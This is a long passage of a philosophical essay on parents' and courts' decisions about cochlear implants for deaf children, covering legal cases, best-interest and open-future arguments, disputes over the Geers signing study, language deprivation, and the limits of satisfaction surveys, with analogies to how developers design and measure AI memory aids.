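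The Goslar judge had a harder question to decide than Feeney. Michigan law let Feeney rule for the parent without deciding how bad it is to be deaf. The German court could act only if the boy was in danger, so it had to judge whether growing up deaf in a signing family endangers a child. The court decided that it doesn't, but did not find that he was better off without an implant, and the reported reasons don't compare the two lives. *Aus der Gutachtenpraxis* (2019), an article in a German medical journal, describes the ruling as placing the parents' right above what others presumed would benefit the child. That is fair, but the parents' right prevailed only because the court saw no danger. The court would probably have overridden that right if the boy had needed a blood transfusion.

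### Why nobody can decide as the baby would

When adults cannot speak for themselves, doctors and lawyers can use substituted judgement, in which a proxy tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. If an unconscious woman had always told her sister that she would refuse a certain operation, the sister should refuse it for her, even if the sister would have agreed to it for herself. This method works only if the patient had views and someone knows what they were.

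A baby has no such views for her parents to work from. They could try to imagine what she would want as an adult, but she could become at least two different adults. One, who got an implant at ten months and grew up among hearing friends, would tell them to go ahead, while the other, who grew up signing and teaches at a Deaf school, would tell them not to. Both may be sincere. The parents' decision helps determine which of these adults she becomes, so they can't rely on her future views to make it.

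Imagining the future adult is still useful. Both women would object to an upbringing that left them unable to follow any language, spoken or signed. When every version of the grown child would object to an option, the parents have a good reason to rule it out. But they can't use this method to choose between two upbringings that would each produce someone who approves of her own.

Larson's sons, at 3 and 4, already had a home language and wanted to go back to their mother. Ouellette notes that bioethicists give children more say as they mature, but that children this young cannot take a meaningful part in a medical decision. Someone else has to decide for them, by a standard that doesn't depend on their participation.

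### Best interests, harm and discretion

The traditional standard is that the proxy should choose whatever is in the child's best interests, all things considered. On one version, parents judge what is best and may take into account their religion or their family's way of life. On another, the answer is objective, and an outsider can tell the parents they are wrong. Feeney used "best interests" in the second sense.

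Nearly every parent would fail the standard if it were applied strictly. Bradfield (2021) objects in *Hearing Parents' Voices*, a paper on parents who refuse implants, that the standard invites moral criticism of any decision short of the best. Parents move for a job, or send children to the second-best school because it is on the bus route. No court would intervene in these decisions, and it would be unreasonable to want one to.

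The physician and ethicist Douglas Diekema therefore proposed a different test for when the state may step in. The state should overrule a parent when the decision would cause harm beyond a set threshold, not whenever a better option exists. According to Bradfield, Diekema requires the harm to be significant, serious, imminent and preventable. American courts have mostly taken a similar approach. In Ouellette's examples, a Massachusetts court ordered chemotherapy for a child who would otherwise have died within months, while a court in Washington state let a mother refuse the amputation of her child's deformed arm, which two doctors had recommended. Courts have sometimes intervened when the child's life was not at risk, as in 1972, when a New York court ordered facial surgery for a child over the mother's religious objection. But Ouellette found that, as of 2011, no court had overridden a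 parent's refusal of a cochlear implant.

The Australian ethicist Lynn Gillam added a second step. She uses the term "zone of parental discretion" for the range of decisions that are good enough, though perhaps not the best. To decide whether a refusal falls within it, one asks first whether following the parents' wishes would harm the child, and then whether overriding them would harm the child more. The second step matters because overriding a harmful decision can do more harm than accepting it.

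Bradfield applies both steps to implants. At the first, he thinks refusal is clearly not the best choice in a mostly hearing world, because deaf people have higher rates of isolation and unemployment. But loving parents, a Deaf community and devices such as flashing alarms offset part of the disadvantage, so he is unsure whether refusal does serious harm. The second step is more decisive, because an implant needs years of fitting, training and practice, most of it at home, whereas a transfusion takes an afternoon and works whether or not the parents approve. If the parents won't do this work, the child may end up with neither good speech nor good signing, and the family will have lost a fight with the state. Bradfield concludes that the refusal falls within the parents' discretion.

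One problem with this argument is that parents' claim becomes stronger the more stubbornly they refuse to cooperate, because their refusal causes part of the harm of overriding them. Larson's lawyer used this when he asked what she was supposed to do with two sons she could not communicate with. The argument is also much weaker if someone else will raise the child, which may be why Feeney was ready to reconsider if Larson permanently lost custody.

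The result also depends on what the family offers instead. Larson and the parents in Goslar could give their sons a full language from birth. Hearing parents who refuse an implant and never learn to sign put their child at risk of language deprivation. That harm seems to meet Diekema's conditions, since it is serious, preventable and, because the sensitive period is short, imminent. But the parents could prevent it by learning to sign and finding other signers for the child, so it is a reason to insist on an accessible language, not necessarily on surgery. The same standard should apply to parents who choose an implant without signing and then find that the device doesn't give their child enough to learn from.

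### Can refusing an implant be neglect?

The philosopher Julian Savulescu would have ruled against Larson. In a 2009 essay that Ouellette quotes at length, he argued that refusing an implant makes a child worse off. He compared the refusal to denying an artificial limb to a child who can get about on crutches, and to deafening a hearing child. He thought competent adults should be free to stay deaf or even become deaf, but that the law should require implants for children who could benefit.

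Savulescu and his fellow philosopher Guy Kahane also rejected the claim that society creates all the disadvantages of being deaf. A deaf person doesn't hear an approaching tiger, whatever other people's attitudes, and she misses music and voices. On this view, parents who refuse an implant neglect their child because they withhold something good that doctors can safely provide.

Bradfield replies that only people who have heard sounds value them. This argument is weak, because a girl kept from school can lose something valuable even if she has never learned enough to miss it. He also argues that deaf people adapt, for instance by becoming better at noticing movement, so the disadvantage is too small to count as neglect. This argument is stronger. Neglect is a failure to give a child what she needs, and a signing family may provide language, affection, schooling and friends. Such a family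 can be mistaken to refuse an implant without neglecting the child.

The comparison with deafening a child also leaves out what an implant involves. Deafening a hearing child destroys an ability she already uses, whereas declining an implant means declining surgery that carries small risks of infection and nerve damage, followed by years of work towards a result that varies a good deal. This difference will not much persuade someone who thinks that only outcomes matter. The two cases would be more alike if implants became safe, effortless and reliable, but they were still very different with the implants of 2002 or 2019.

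### Does an implant keep the future open?

Savulescu also argues that an implant gives the child an extra option, because a hearing adult can become deaf if she wants to, but a deaf adult cannot easily become hearing.

The idea comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that some rights belong only to adults but can be violated by parents years in advance. Dena Davis gives the example of marriage. A six-year-old cannot choose a husband, but she will have that right one day, so her parents may not irrevocably promise her to someone now. Feinberg called such rights rights-in-trust. Parents hold them for the child until she can use them, and together they make up her right to an open future. He thought the state should step in when parents are about to violate one of these rights, because the child cannot defend it herself.

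Davis applied this to couples who use genetic screening to ensure that they have a deaf child. She argued that their choice limits the child whether deafness is a disability or a culture. If it is a disability, it narrows the child's choice of work and partners, and if it is a culture, the parents have confined her to one that she will find hard to leave. Davis did not say that every deaf child must have an implant, though Ouellette thinks Davis's reasoning would support a mandate if the surgery were free of risk and always worked.

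The argument fits implants better than it fits screening. Screening selects which child is born, and a deaf child selected this way could never have been a hearing one. A baby whose parents are considering an implant already exists, and she could grow up with or without it.

Parents who refuse an implant limit their child's later options, because speaking easily depends on an early start. Larson told the school that her boys could decide about implants when they were older, and some ethicists also recommend waiting until the child can consent. Bradfield answers that some operations, such as corrective eye surgery, give their full benefit only in childhood. Waiting therefore has mostly the same effect as refusing, even when parents mean it as respect for the child's choice.

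Implanting a child also closes off more than natural hearing and later treatments. Savulescu is right that the child can switch the device off at eighteen, but that won't give her a childhood among signers or the fluency that comes with it, because signing has a sensitive period too. She would also no longer hear the spoken language she was raised in. Savulescu adds that he knows of no hearing adult who has freely chosen to become deaf. But hearing adults have built their lives around sound, just as the deaf adults who declined implants had built theirs around signing, so this is weak evidence about which life was more open at the start.

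The loss of signing comes mostly from what families do after the surgery. Ouellette reported in 2011 that specialists strongly advised parents to use speech only, at home and at school. Barišić interviewed a woman in Vienna whose mother could have let her both speak and sign, but forbade signing after a school head said it would get her daughter nowhere. The daughter got her first implant at two and a half and speaks well. She secretly learned to sign from classmates, and says she feels at home in neither the deaf nor the hearing world.

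An implant together with early signing therefore keeps more options open than either alone, and the open-future argument best supports that choice for a hearing family that can manage both. The case is less clear for a family like Larson's. Her sons might have gained speech but become less close to a mother who did not use it, and the argument gives no way to weigh that closeness against job prospects. Every upbringing rules out many possible lives, and few people object that most children will never be concert pianists, so a proxy has to rank the options to decide which ones matter enough to protect. Hearing and Deaf parents rank them differently, and appealing to the child's future choices was supposed to avoid that disagreement.

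### Where parents get their information

Barišić also describes an Austrian couple with a deaf baby who argued about implants. Frank, who hears and grew up among hearing people, thought an extra sense could do no harm. Simone hears too, but her parents are deaf and her first language is sign. She thought her son was a healthy child with a language and could not see what the implant was for. Both parents loved the baby and had heard the same diagnosis, but they disagreed largely because of what each had grown up with.

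Most parents of deaf children start from Frank's position. *Factors Influencing Parental Decision-Making in Pediatric Cochlear Implantation* (Rosenbluth and Mayrovitz, 2026) reviewed 25 studies from countries including the United States, Japan, India and South Africa. Parents with one deaf child and no earlier contact with deafness tended to rely heavily on clinicians and reported more uncertainty after the surgery. Those with deaf relatives or other deaf children already knew something about the possibilities and decided more deliberately.

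In at least six studies, clinicians gave parents differing accounts of who was suitable for an implant, what to expect and how much training would follow. Some parents got conflicting explanations of what would count as success. Several studies also found mixed advice about whether the child should use sign language. Parents trusted clinicians more and felt less torn when the explanations were clear and consistent. Written material often didn't help, and one study found that most online brochures were too hard for many of their intended readers.

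In 10 of the 25 studies, parents worried about the child's identity, communication or place in society, and at least eight studies documented high levels of stress. Cost was a barrier in at least seven, often because of travel, therapy and batteries more than the operation. Other families and online groups influenced some parents, and meeting Deaf role models led some to put signing first or delay surgery. Many of the studies were small sets of interviews, and the reviewers did not formally assess their quality, so the counts show which concerns recur but not how common they are among parents.

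These findings complicate the case for leaving the decision to parents, which usually rests on the claim that they know their child best. Parents may know their child's temperament better than anyone, but that does not tell them what it is like to grow up signing, or how much work an implant will be in its third year. They depend for that on the people they happen to meet, who in the first weeks are usually clinicians. A surgeon in Vienna told Barišić that he keeps the Deaf association's leaflets in his clinic and always mentions sign language, and that practically all parents still want the implant at once. That may well be what they want, but a leaflet conveys little of what a signing life is like, and parents who have met surgeons but no deaf adults have had little chance to form a different preference.

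This suggests that parents can have full legal authority over the decision while other people determine most of what goes into it. It does not show that a judge or a doctor would choose better. Dusel said at the Berlin conference that parents will be reproached whatever they decide. If they choose the implant, people say they have not accepted their child as she is, and if they refuse it, she may one day blame them for the chance she missed.

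### When the proxy is a developer

Substituted judgement can work for Helen in most things because, unlike a baby, she has fifty years of opinions about friendship, and her AI glasses can ask her when her wishes are unclear. It is harder to apply where the glasses will change the opinions they are supposed to follow.

Suppose the developer has to choose whether the glasses show a person's name at once by default or wait five seconds so that Helen can try to remember it. If they show it at once, she will probably stop trying within a few months, whereas the delay keeps her in practice but causes many awkward pauses. Suppose also that users in a trial are equally pleased with whichever setting they began with. The developer still has to ship one of them and can't use satisfaction scores to choose, for the same reason that the two imagined daughters could not advise their parents.

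A proxy in this position can make sure that a choice gets made in time, rule out options that every later version of the user would regret, keep the alternatives within reach, and explain them honestly beforehand. But it cannot discover what the user "really" wants when her wants will depend on the choice it makes. It also needs authority as well as good judgement. Feeney was sure that the implants would help but had no right to order them. Similarly, an AI system may correctly predict that Helen would be happier relying on it, but that does not give it her permission to bring this about.

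Developers also have a weaker claim to act as proxies than parents do. Courts defer to parents because they presume that parents' affection will lead them to act in the child's interests. Parents also live with the result. A developer doesn't know Helen, earns money if she uses the product more, and makes the same choice for millions of people. If a family chooses badly, people can compare its child with the children of families who chose differently. If nearly everyone keeps a developer's default, there are few people to compare with.

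In practice the developer's position is closer to the clinic's, since the developer describes the options and the user formally decides. But even adults with every right to refuse can feel unable to. Vanessa Ahuja, an official at the German labour ministry, told the Berlin conference that disabled people feared being pressured to use digitally controlled aids such as exoskeletons, and feared that others would not understand if they declined. Users who have heard only from the manufacturer are in much the same position as parents who have met only surgeons, and would benefit from hearing from people who gave the product up or never wanted it.

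The closest match to the implant case is a young child's use of an AI system. If a six-year-old has an assistant that turns her half-formed thoughts into finished sentences, her parents have the authority to allow it, the developer decides how much it does for her, and neither can ask her what she will think of it at thirty. They can still make sure she learns to write without it, so that the choice between writing for herself and using a machine is hers as an adult and hasn't already been made for her.

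## By whose measure is an implant a benefit?

Much of the testimony in Larson's case was about how well implants work. Researchers can test what a child with an implant hears, how clearly she speaks, whether she has mastered any language, how she does at school, how well she and her family understand each other, or how happy she is. An implant can do well on some of these measures and badly on others, so whether it is judged a benefit depends heavily on which ones are used.

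Even two tests of spoken language can seem to give conflicting results. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants* followed 278 children in Chicago, Melbourne and Hong Kong. In Chicago, the average score of the English-learning children rose from 75 before surgery to 292 three years later. In Melbourne, the average rose from 74 to 85 over two years and then fell to 70 in the third. The Melbourne children had probably not lost any language. Their scores were relative to hearing children of the same age, who were also learning fast, so a child could make progress and still fall further behind. Parents need a score like Chicago's if they want to know whether the implant is helping, or one like Melbourne's if they want to know whether their daughter will keep up in class.

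Results at school can look better than either. *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants* describes 50 people aged 12 to 22 who got implants before they were two and a half. All but one communicated in spoken language, and they attended mainstream schools. But the researchers invited only people who followed the standard curriculum, fewer than half of those eligible took part, and the parents were highly educated. The study is good evidence of how well an implant can turn out, but not of typical results.

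An implant's benefit can also be measured by wellbeing. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* (Lillo-Martin, Chen Pichler and Gale, 2025) cites a Danish study of 334 deaf children, who had far more psychological and social difficulties than hearing children. Those with good language skills did not, whether they spoke or signed, so a speech test would have counted signers who were doing well as failures.

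### The Geers study

The best-known dispute over measures began in June 2017. In *Early Sign Language Exposure and Cochlear Implantation Benefits*, Geers, Mitchell and colleagues (2017) asked whether children with implants do better if their parents also sign. They followed 97 children from six American implant centres through primary school. The children had hearing parents and had received their implants by about the age of three.

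The researchers grouped the children by what their parents reported about signing. In 35 families nobody had signed with the child. The other 62 families had signed at least 10 per cent of the time, and the researchers divided them into those who stopped within about a year of the implant's activation and those who were still signing three years after it.

The children whose families never signed recognised speech better over the first three years, and near the end of primary school more than 70 per cent of them had spoken language appropriate for their age, compared with 39 per cent of the children whose families signed for three years or more. On average, 70 per cent of their speech was intelligible, compared with 51 per cent for children who had seen signing. Madell (2017) adds in *The Debate That Never Ends* that the share of children with delayed reading rose during primary school from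 11 to 23 per cent among those who had seen no signing, and from under 20 to over 50 per cent among those who had.

Geers called the study the most compelling support yet for relying on spoken language. Her co-author Andrea Warner-Czyz was more careful in Medical Xpress' *For children with cochlear implants, oral communication may provide better outcomes* (2017), saying that signing may not be the easiest route for parents who want their child to speak and read as well as hearing children do. Her advice depends on parents having that goal.

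An editorial about the study expressed hope that it would help end the debate between advocates of signing and advocates of speech alone, according to Deaf News Today's *Ann Geers of the University of Texas at Dallas* (2017). Instead, about 25 deaf and hearing scientists wrote to the journal to dispute it.

### What the critics disputed

Some critics objected to what the study counted as signing. It pooled American Sign Language (ASL) with baby signs and several codes that represent English on the hands. ASL has its own grammar, which a child cannot learn from a code for English. Caselli, Hall and Lillo-Martin (2017), in *Operationalization and Measurement of Sign Language*, also thought the 10 per cent threshold was far too low, since nobody believes a child can thrive on so little of any language. On this view, the study's conclusions about sign language were based on exposure to a smattering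 of signs.

Another objection was that the causation might be reversed, with poor speech leading families to keep signing. Carol Katarsky, an American mother, described the opposite case to Samuels (2017), in *Fierce Debate Over Sign-Language Use by Some Deaf Students*. Her son got his implants the day after his first birthday and stopped signing within a few months of their activation, and she stopped too. If children who take to speech give up signing, children who struggle with speech will be overrepresented among the families still signing after three years.

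An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 families all sign at first, and signing makes no difference to speech. The implant works well for 60 children and poorly for 40. Of the 60 families whose children do well, 45 stop signing because they no longer need it. Of the 40 whose children struggle, only 10 stop. Among the 55 families who stopped, 82 per cent of the children do well with speech, compared with 33 per cent among the 45 who kept signing. That gap is wider than the one Geers found, even though signing had no effect on speech in this example.

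This does not fully explain her results. If signing made no difference, the children whose families stopped early should have done better than those whose families never signed, because many of the struggling children would have stayed among the long-term signers. But by the end of primary school, the never-signing children were ahead of both other groups. They may have been a selected group too. Martin, Napoli and Smith, three of the other critics, pointed out that the study had no group for families who started signing only after the implant, as parents may do when speech is not coming. The researchers also left out 40 eligible children for lack of follow-up data, and families may stop coming to appointments when a child does badly. The children whose families went on signing had also heard much less well at the start.

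Geers and her colleagues had acknowledged part of this when they remarked that some families might have kept signing "because their child was slow to develop speech perception abilities" (quoted in DeLuzio, 2026, *Spoken language vs Sign Language*).

The remaining objection was to the goal of "age-appropriate" scores, which meant scores no lower than one standard deviation below the average for hearing children. About 84 per cent of hearing children score that well. *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech* (Hall, Hall and Caselli, 2019) notes that early in primary school, 49 per cent of the never-signing children fell below this line, three times the share expected among hearing children. Many caught up later, but by then they had spent years without full command of any language. The study also did not test how well any child signed, so a girl with poor English who was fluent in ASL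 would have got the same score as a girl with equally poor English and no other language, though their prospects are very different.

According to Samuels, Geers replied that she wanted to study what parents actually do. Advocates had claimed that any signing helps, and her results suggested otherwise. She thought frequent signing might take time from the listening practice an implant requires. She also defended the goal, because hearing parents understandably want a child to grow up with their language and join their society.

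Her reply is a strong argument against the claim that a little signing will improve a child's speech, and families do need to know what happens in homes like theirs. But the study is poor evidence that signing harms speech, because it can't separate the effect of signing from families' reasons for continuing to sign. It also offers no evidence about children who have learned ASL well.

### The harm that a speech test misses

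If a child has some speech but no full language, a speech test may record progress while she suffers language deprivation. Hall and colleagues think people overlook this harm because it is so common among deaf children. Adults look for a disorder when a hearing child hasn't mastered a first language by five, but if the child is deaf, they may put it down to her deafness. The usual cause is that nobody gave her a language she could fully perceive.

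The damage extends beyond language. UConn Today's *To Young Brains, Language Is Language, Whether Signed or Spoken* describes a study of 123 children, 77 of them deaf or hard of hearing. Parents rated the children's self-control and planning, such as whether a child could follow a two-step instruction. The age at which children first had access to a language, signed or spoken, predicted these ratings, but deafness itself did not. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports harm to the understanding of small numbers as well.

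These studies have a weakness too, because most deaf children with a language from birth have deaf parents, who differ from hearing parents in more than language. For instance, they know how to get a deaf baby's attention and may be less distressed by the diagnosis. Still, the evidence is more convincing than a single comparison of families would be, because it covers several abilities and because deaf adults who learned a first language late have lasting difficulties with grammar.

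In *Language acquisition for deaf children*, the Deaf culture scholar Tom Humphries and his colleagues treat language deprivation as a medical harm because it can result from medical advice. Some clinicians tell parents not to sign, believing that a child who finds signing easy will lose the motivation to speak. Some programmes have required parents to agree to this in writing. The parents wait and try new exercises. By the time it is clear that the child is not learning to speak, often once the child is at school, the sensitive period for learning language may be over.

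A regulator could easily miss this harm. The complications of an implant include infection, facial nerve damage, dizziness and device failure. A child who has none of these but has no language would not be counted, because neither the surgeon nor the device failed. To count her, someone has to treat the device, the training and the advice as one treatment, and check at age five whether she has a language.

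Gale and Martin (2026), in *Deaf children's early sign language access*, go further and argue that the main problem arising from deafness is language deprivation, which is not a medical problem. If they are right, an implant is a benefit insofar as it prevents language deprivation. Signing is then another way to prevent it, rather than at most an aid to treating hearing loss with an implant, and the question is which is more likely to work for a given child.

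### Growing up with both

Many researchers now recommend that deaf children learn both a sign language and a spoken one. Children who do are called bimodal bilinguals, because their two languages use different senses. Opponents of this upbringing have made two main arguments, one about the brain and one about time.

One argument against early signing is that brain areas normally used for hearing will adapt to signing and become less available for sound. Brain scans link stronger visual activity in these areas with poorer speech perception, but Pontecorvo, Higgins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning a Sign Language Does Not Hinder Acquisition of a Spoken Language* that a long period without any language could cause both. Children with implants who have signed from birth are a good test, because if the argument is right, signing should have harmed them most. Davidson, Lillo-Martin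 and Chen Pichler (2014) tested five such children and found their English comparable to that of hearing children who also signed with deaf parents. In *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users*, Nematova, Zinszer and colleagues (2024) tested how well 18 young adults with implants could tell speech sounds apart. Those who got their implants early did better, but the age at which they first saw ASL made no difference. Both studies are small, but their results count against the prediction that early signing ruins a child's chance of speech.

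The argument about time is harder to dismiss. A child has only so many waking hours, and most hearing parents sign badly at first. The audiologist Jane Madell, who favours speech alone, compares their signing to her own attempts at Italian, and writes that she would pity any child who had to learn it from her. Hall and colleagues reply that hearing bilinguals manage with half their time in each language. But they also cite estimates that a child needs between 35 and 65 per cent of her input in a language to master it on time, and a family that signs a tenth of the time falls far short of that.

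Hearing parents can do better if they have help. Pontecorvo and colleagues studied 56 deaf children under about five who had hearing parents and were learning both a sign language and English. Children who knew more signs also tended to know more English words. As a group, the children had English vocabularies about as large as those earlier studies found in deaf children learning only English, and their sign and English vocabularies together matched the vocabularies of hearing children. Families who learn to sign well may be unusually committed, and some children are good at languages, so signing may not have caused the larger English vocabularies. But if signing crowded out speech, the children who knew more signs should have known fewer English words.

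Lillo-Martin and colleagues followed three children with implants whose hearing parents started learning ASL from scratch. One family started when their daughter was two months old, 17 months before her surgery. A deaf teacher worked with each family in six-week blocks over 48 weeks. All three children developed strong language and did as well as expected for their age on tests of thinking. The study shows that this is possible, but it followed only three motivated families with a private teacher, so it can't show that such results are typical.

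Signing may also help if it lasts only until the implant works. *Exposure to sign language prior and after cochlear implantation* (Delcenserie, Genesee and Champoux, 2024) reports better memory in children whose hearing parents had signed to them before surgery, and further gains in language when the parents continued for a few months afterwards. One of the children in Geers's study, Grace Kowal, had signed before she got her implant at 11 months. At 15 she was doing at least as well as her hearing classmates, and she told Samuels she hoped the study would not persuade parents to stop signing. Her mother had valued signing because it let her communicate with her daughter before Grace could hear.

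Reviews disagree about how signing affects deaf children's speech. *The Effect of Sign Language* covered six studies of 259 children and found that those who signed spoke at least as well as those who didn't. *Spoken language development in children with cochlear implants exposed to Sign Language* (2025) concluded that the evidence cannot establish whether signing helps or harms speech. The second conclusion is safer because the studies are small and define signing differently. Morgan, Figueroa and de Diego-Lázaro (2026), in *Language and Cognitive Development in Deaf Children*, add that researchers' own view of deafness can affect what they see. Some researchers credit signing with every good result even when the children also hear a lot of speech, and others look only at gains in speech.

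The better case for raising a child with both languages is that signing is insurance against the implant working badly. Morgan and colleagues report that most deaf children of school age now score in the average range for language, but about 30 per cent have lasting difficulties, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will. Parents who sign may spend many evenings on a language their daughter turns out not to need. But if they don't sign and the implant works badly, she may reach school without a language, and she can't get those years back. That is so much worse that signing makes sense even if it does nothing for speech.

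Sign language is useful as insurance only if the child gets enough of it. For *Navigating sign language learning* (2025), Ritmeester, Sümer and colleagues interviewed 21 hearing Dutch parents about the many difficulties of learning to sign. An official who tells such parents to use both languages, but doesn't provide a teacher or other signers, is recommending something close to what Geers measured.

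### Three accounts of a good life

None of these tests measures welfare directly. Clear speech matters because of what it lets a person do, enjoy or become, and philosophers disagree about which of those makes a life go well. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted their theories of welfare into three groups.

According to the first view, hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. An implant therefore benefits a child if it makes her experience more pleasant over her life. Enjoying music would count in its favour, and the tiring effort of listening through the device at school would count against it. A hedonist would care more about how the child feels day to day than about her score on a hearing test.

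Desire-satisfaction theories say instead that a life goes well when a person gets what she wants. These theories suit adults. For example, someone who has lost her hearing and badly misses her grandchildren's voices benefits from an implant even if her mood never changes. The theories are much less useful for a baby, whose later desires will depend partly on whether she gets the implant. Fulfilling her parents' wish for a child who speaks benefits her only if it serves something she wants herself.

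Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On these theories, whether deafness is a loss depends on what the list includes. If it includes hearing music, every deaf person lacks a good by definition, but if it instead includes enjoying beauty, a signer may find that in poetry or painting. The broader entry seems closer to what makes music valuable, but something specific to sound could be good in its own right, and people who have heard it are better placed to say so.

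On all three accounts, language deprivation is terrible for a child. It leaves her isolated and frustrated, prevents her from getting most of what she will want, and cuts her off from knowledge and friendship. So parents and clinics have a good reason to put mastery of some language ahead of speech, and they can agree on it without first settling what welfare is.

### Is deafness a bad difference?

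In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability, a category in which she includes deafness, makes a person different from most people but does not by itself make her worse off overall. She calls this the mere-difference view. On this view, a deaf person who has a full language is not worse off overall just because she is deaf. Barnes rejects the bad-difference view, on which a disability would still make people worse off if society accommodated them fully. She compares being disabled to being gay, which can make a life harder, mainly because of how other people behave.

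Barnes accepts that a disability can be bad in some respects, and that it can be bad overall for particular people. A deaf woman may miss out on birdsong and still have as good a life as she would have had with hearing, because being deaf also brings her things she values. Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives. Critics answer that people adapt to what they have, so their satisfaction may be weak evidence.

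Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane, who argued, against Larson's side, that deafness has disadvantages no society could remove, define disability differently. They count a lasting trait as a disability if it lowers a person's welfare in her actual circumstances, setting aside the effects of prejudice. Deafness can meet this definition even where nobody is prejudiced and every alarm has a flashing light, because a deaf person still goes without music she might have loved.

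The sharper disagreement is about social circumstances that don't involve prejudice. Most people cannot sign, for example, because they have never had a reason to learn. Savulescu and Kahane can count the isolation this causes deaf people as a harm of deafness, because it lowers their welfare in the world as it is. Barnes can attribute it to a society that fails to accommodate a minority. The two sides could agree about every fact of a deaf girl's life and still disagree about whether her deafness is bad for her. Her parents have to choose for the world she will live in, so they can't ignore the isolation. But they are also part of that world, and can remove much of her isolation by learning to sign.

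### The test case of Martha's Vineyard

Martha's Vineyard is the closest thing to an experiment on this question, because hearing people there could sign. Hereditary deafness was common on the island for more than two centuries. In the town of Chilmark in the nineteenth century, about one person in 25 was deaf, and hearing children picked up signing as they picked up English. The anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce interviewed elderly islanders for *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language* (1985). When she asked a woman in her eighties about islanders handicapped by deafness, the woman said they weren't handicapped, "they were just deaf." Deaf islanders farmed, fished, married hearing people and held town offices. Many had been to the deaf school in Hartford, Connecticut, and some hearing neighbours with less schooling asked them to explain documents.

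This supports Barnes on an important point, because much of the disadvantage people attribute to deafness disappeared when other people signed. But it doesn't show that all of it did. The last of these deaf islanders died in 1952, so Groce had to rely mostly on the memories of hearing people, who may have been sentimental about their deaf neighbours or unaware of their difficulties. Nobody measured the deaf islanders' welfare, and they still couldn't hear a fiddle or a call for help in the dark. Savulescu and Kahane can therefore accept everything Groce found and still say that deafness was a disadvantage there, though a much smaller one than elsewhere.

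If a surgeon had offered implants in Chilmark in 1850, a child would have faced an operation and years of training to understand people who already signed to her. She would have been able to hear music and warnings and to talk with mainlanders, but she would have gained much less than a child does today in a town where nobody signs. The two children could still have had identical scores on a speech test. How much an implant benefits a child therefore depends on who around her can sign as well as on how well it works.

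Few places could become like Chilmark. In rich countries, about one child in 1,000 is born deaf, so most hearing people never meet a deaf person often enough to learn to sign. A family, nursery or school can still learn to sign with one deaf child, but that won't help her much at the supermarket, where an implant may.

### Scoring an AI aid on what it does best

Companies judge AI products largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. Suppose the maker of Helen's glasses reports that wearers can name 95 per cent of the people at a party with the glasses on and 60 per cent without them. The figures are accurate, and someone who dreads forgetting names will want to know them. But they measure how well the glasses do the task they were built for, much as a speech test does for an implant, and not whether Helen's friendships are better.

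A fairer test would start with something Helen could achieve with or without the glasses, as a child can master a language with or without an implant. For example, we could ask whether her friends feel that she knows them, and whether she calls when a friend's father is sick. A notebook, a good listener's habits or the glasses could each help her do this. But Helen used to care about remembering people herself, just as many hearing parents care which language their child speaks, and a test that ignores how she does it gives that wish no weight.

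Taking the glasses away from someone who has relied on them for two years shows how much she needs them now, but the glasses may have caused some of that need. A better test would compare her with similar people who spent those two years with a well-taught alternative. Critics of AI aids need the same care in their comparisons. If heavy users of the glasses have worse memories, the glasses may have weakened their memories, or people with failing memories may use the glasses more. The results should also include users who gave up in the first month and the people whom users talk to.

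A poor measure can do more damage with an AI aid than with an implant. A speech test doesn't alter the implant it assesses, but developers can train an AI system to score higher on the measure they use. If they reward the glasses for how many names Helen gets right, the glasses may start to prompt her earlier and more often, including when she was about to remember the name herself.

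## Does approval after the change show that the change was right?

An adult who grew up with an implant knows things about it that her parents could only guess at when they chose it. If she is glad they chose it, that might seem to prove they were right. Researchers have asked several groups of implant users, and nearly everyone who answered approved.

Gregory's *Cochlear implants*, a British booklet from 2007, reports interviews with 29 people aged 13 to 17, most of whom had used an implant for at least seven years. None of those who got one young criticised their parents for the decision or resented having no part in it. "I respect them for making the decision," one said. Positive comments about the implant outnumbered negative ones nine to one, although ten of the 29 worried about it going wrong.

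Leonhardt and Fiocchetta (2025), in *CI-Träger der ersten Generation*, interviewed 14 people in Germany who had received implants by 1990, when no long-term results were available. All 14 thought they had made the right decision. One no longer used the device and had never gained useful hearing from it, but did not regret trying it and would recommend it to anyone.

The German interviewees had chosen implants for themselves, mostly in their thirties and forties, and nearly all had lost hearing they once had. They described life before the implant as unbearable, and several said they had nothing to lose. Their approval is therefore weak evidence about implanting babies. The person who stopped using the implant still approved of the decision after the device failed. Someone can be glad to have taken a chance without thinking it helped, so asking people about the decision may not measure how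 much they benefited.

Larger surveys of people who got implants as children have had similar results. *Young Adults with CI Matter* (2024), from CIICA, an international network for implant users, reports that 82 of 84 respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with their implants. *Growing Up With a Cochlear Implant* reports very high satisfaction with life among 41 of the 61 people eligible for an American study.

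### The people who did not answer

The British researchers invited 128 young people, chosen at random from two implant programmes. Only 33 agreed, and 29 were interviewed. Even if those 29 had been a perfect random sample, finding no critics among them would be compatible with about one in ten of all young users being critics.

Self-selection could hide many more resentful teenagers. Suppose 24 of the 128 resented their parents' decision and 5 per cent of them replied to the invitation, while 31 per cent of the other 104 did. About 33 people would reply, as in the real study, but only about one of them would be resentful, and there would be about a three in ten chance that none were. Nobody has shown that resentful teenagers are so reluctant to take part, but the interview results are consistent with nearly a fifth of the group feeling this way.

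CIICA recruited respondents through its own network and member organisations, which people are more likely to join if their implants matter to them. None of the respondents had stopped wearing the device. The people with the worst outcomes from implants may also be the hardest to survey, since someone without a full language will struggle with a questionnaire or interview.

Researchers who follow up a clinic's patients can avoid some of these problems. In *Rates of long-term cochlear implant use in children* (2014), researchers tried to trace about 474 children and reached 402. Five years after surgery, 93 per cent used the implant at least eight hours a day, and after ten years 88 per cent did. These figures are evidence against a large hidden group who reject their implants in childhood, but not against rejection later in life.

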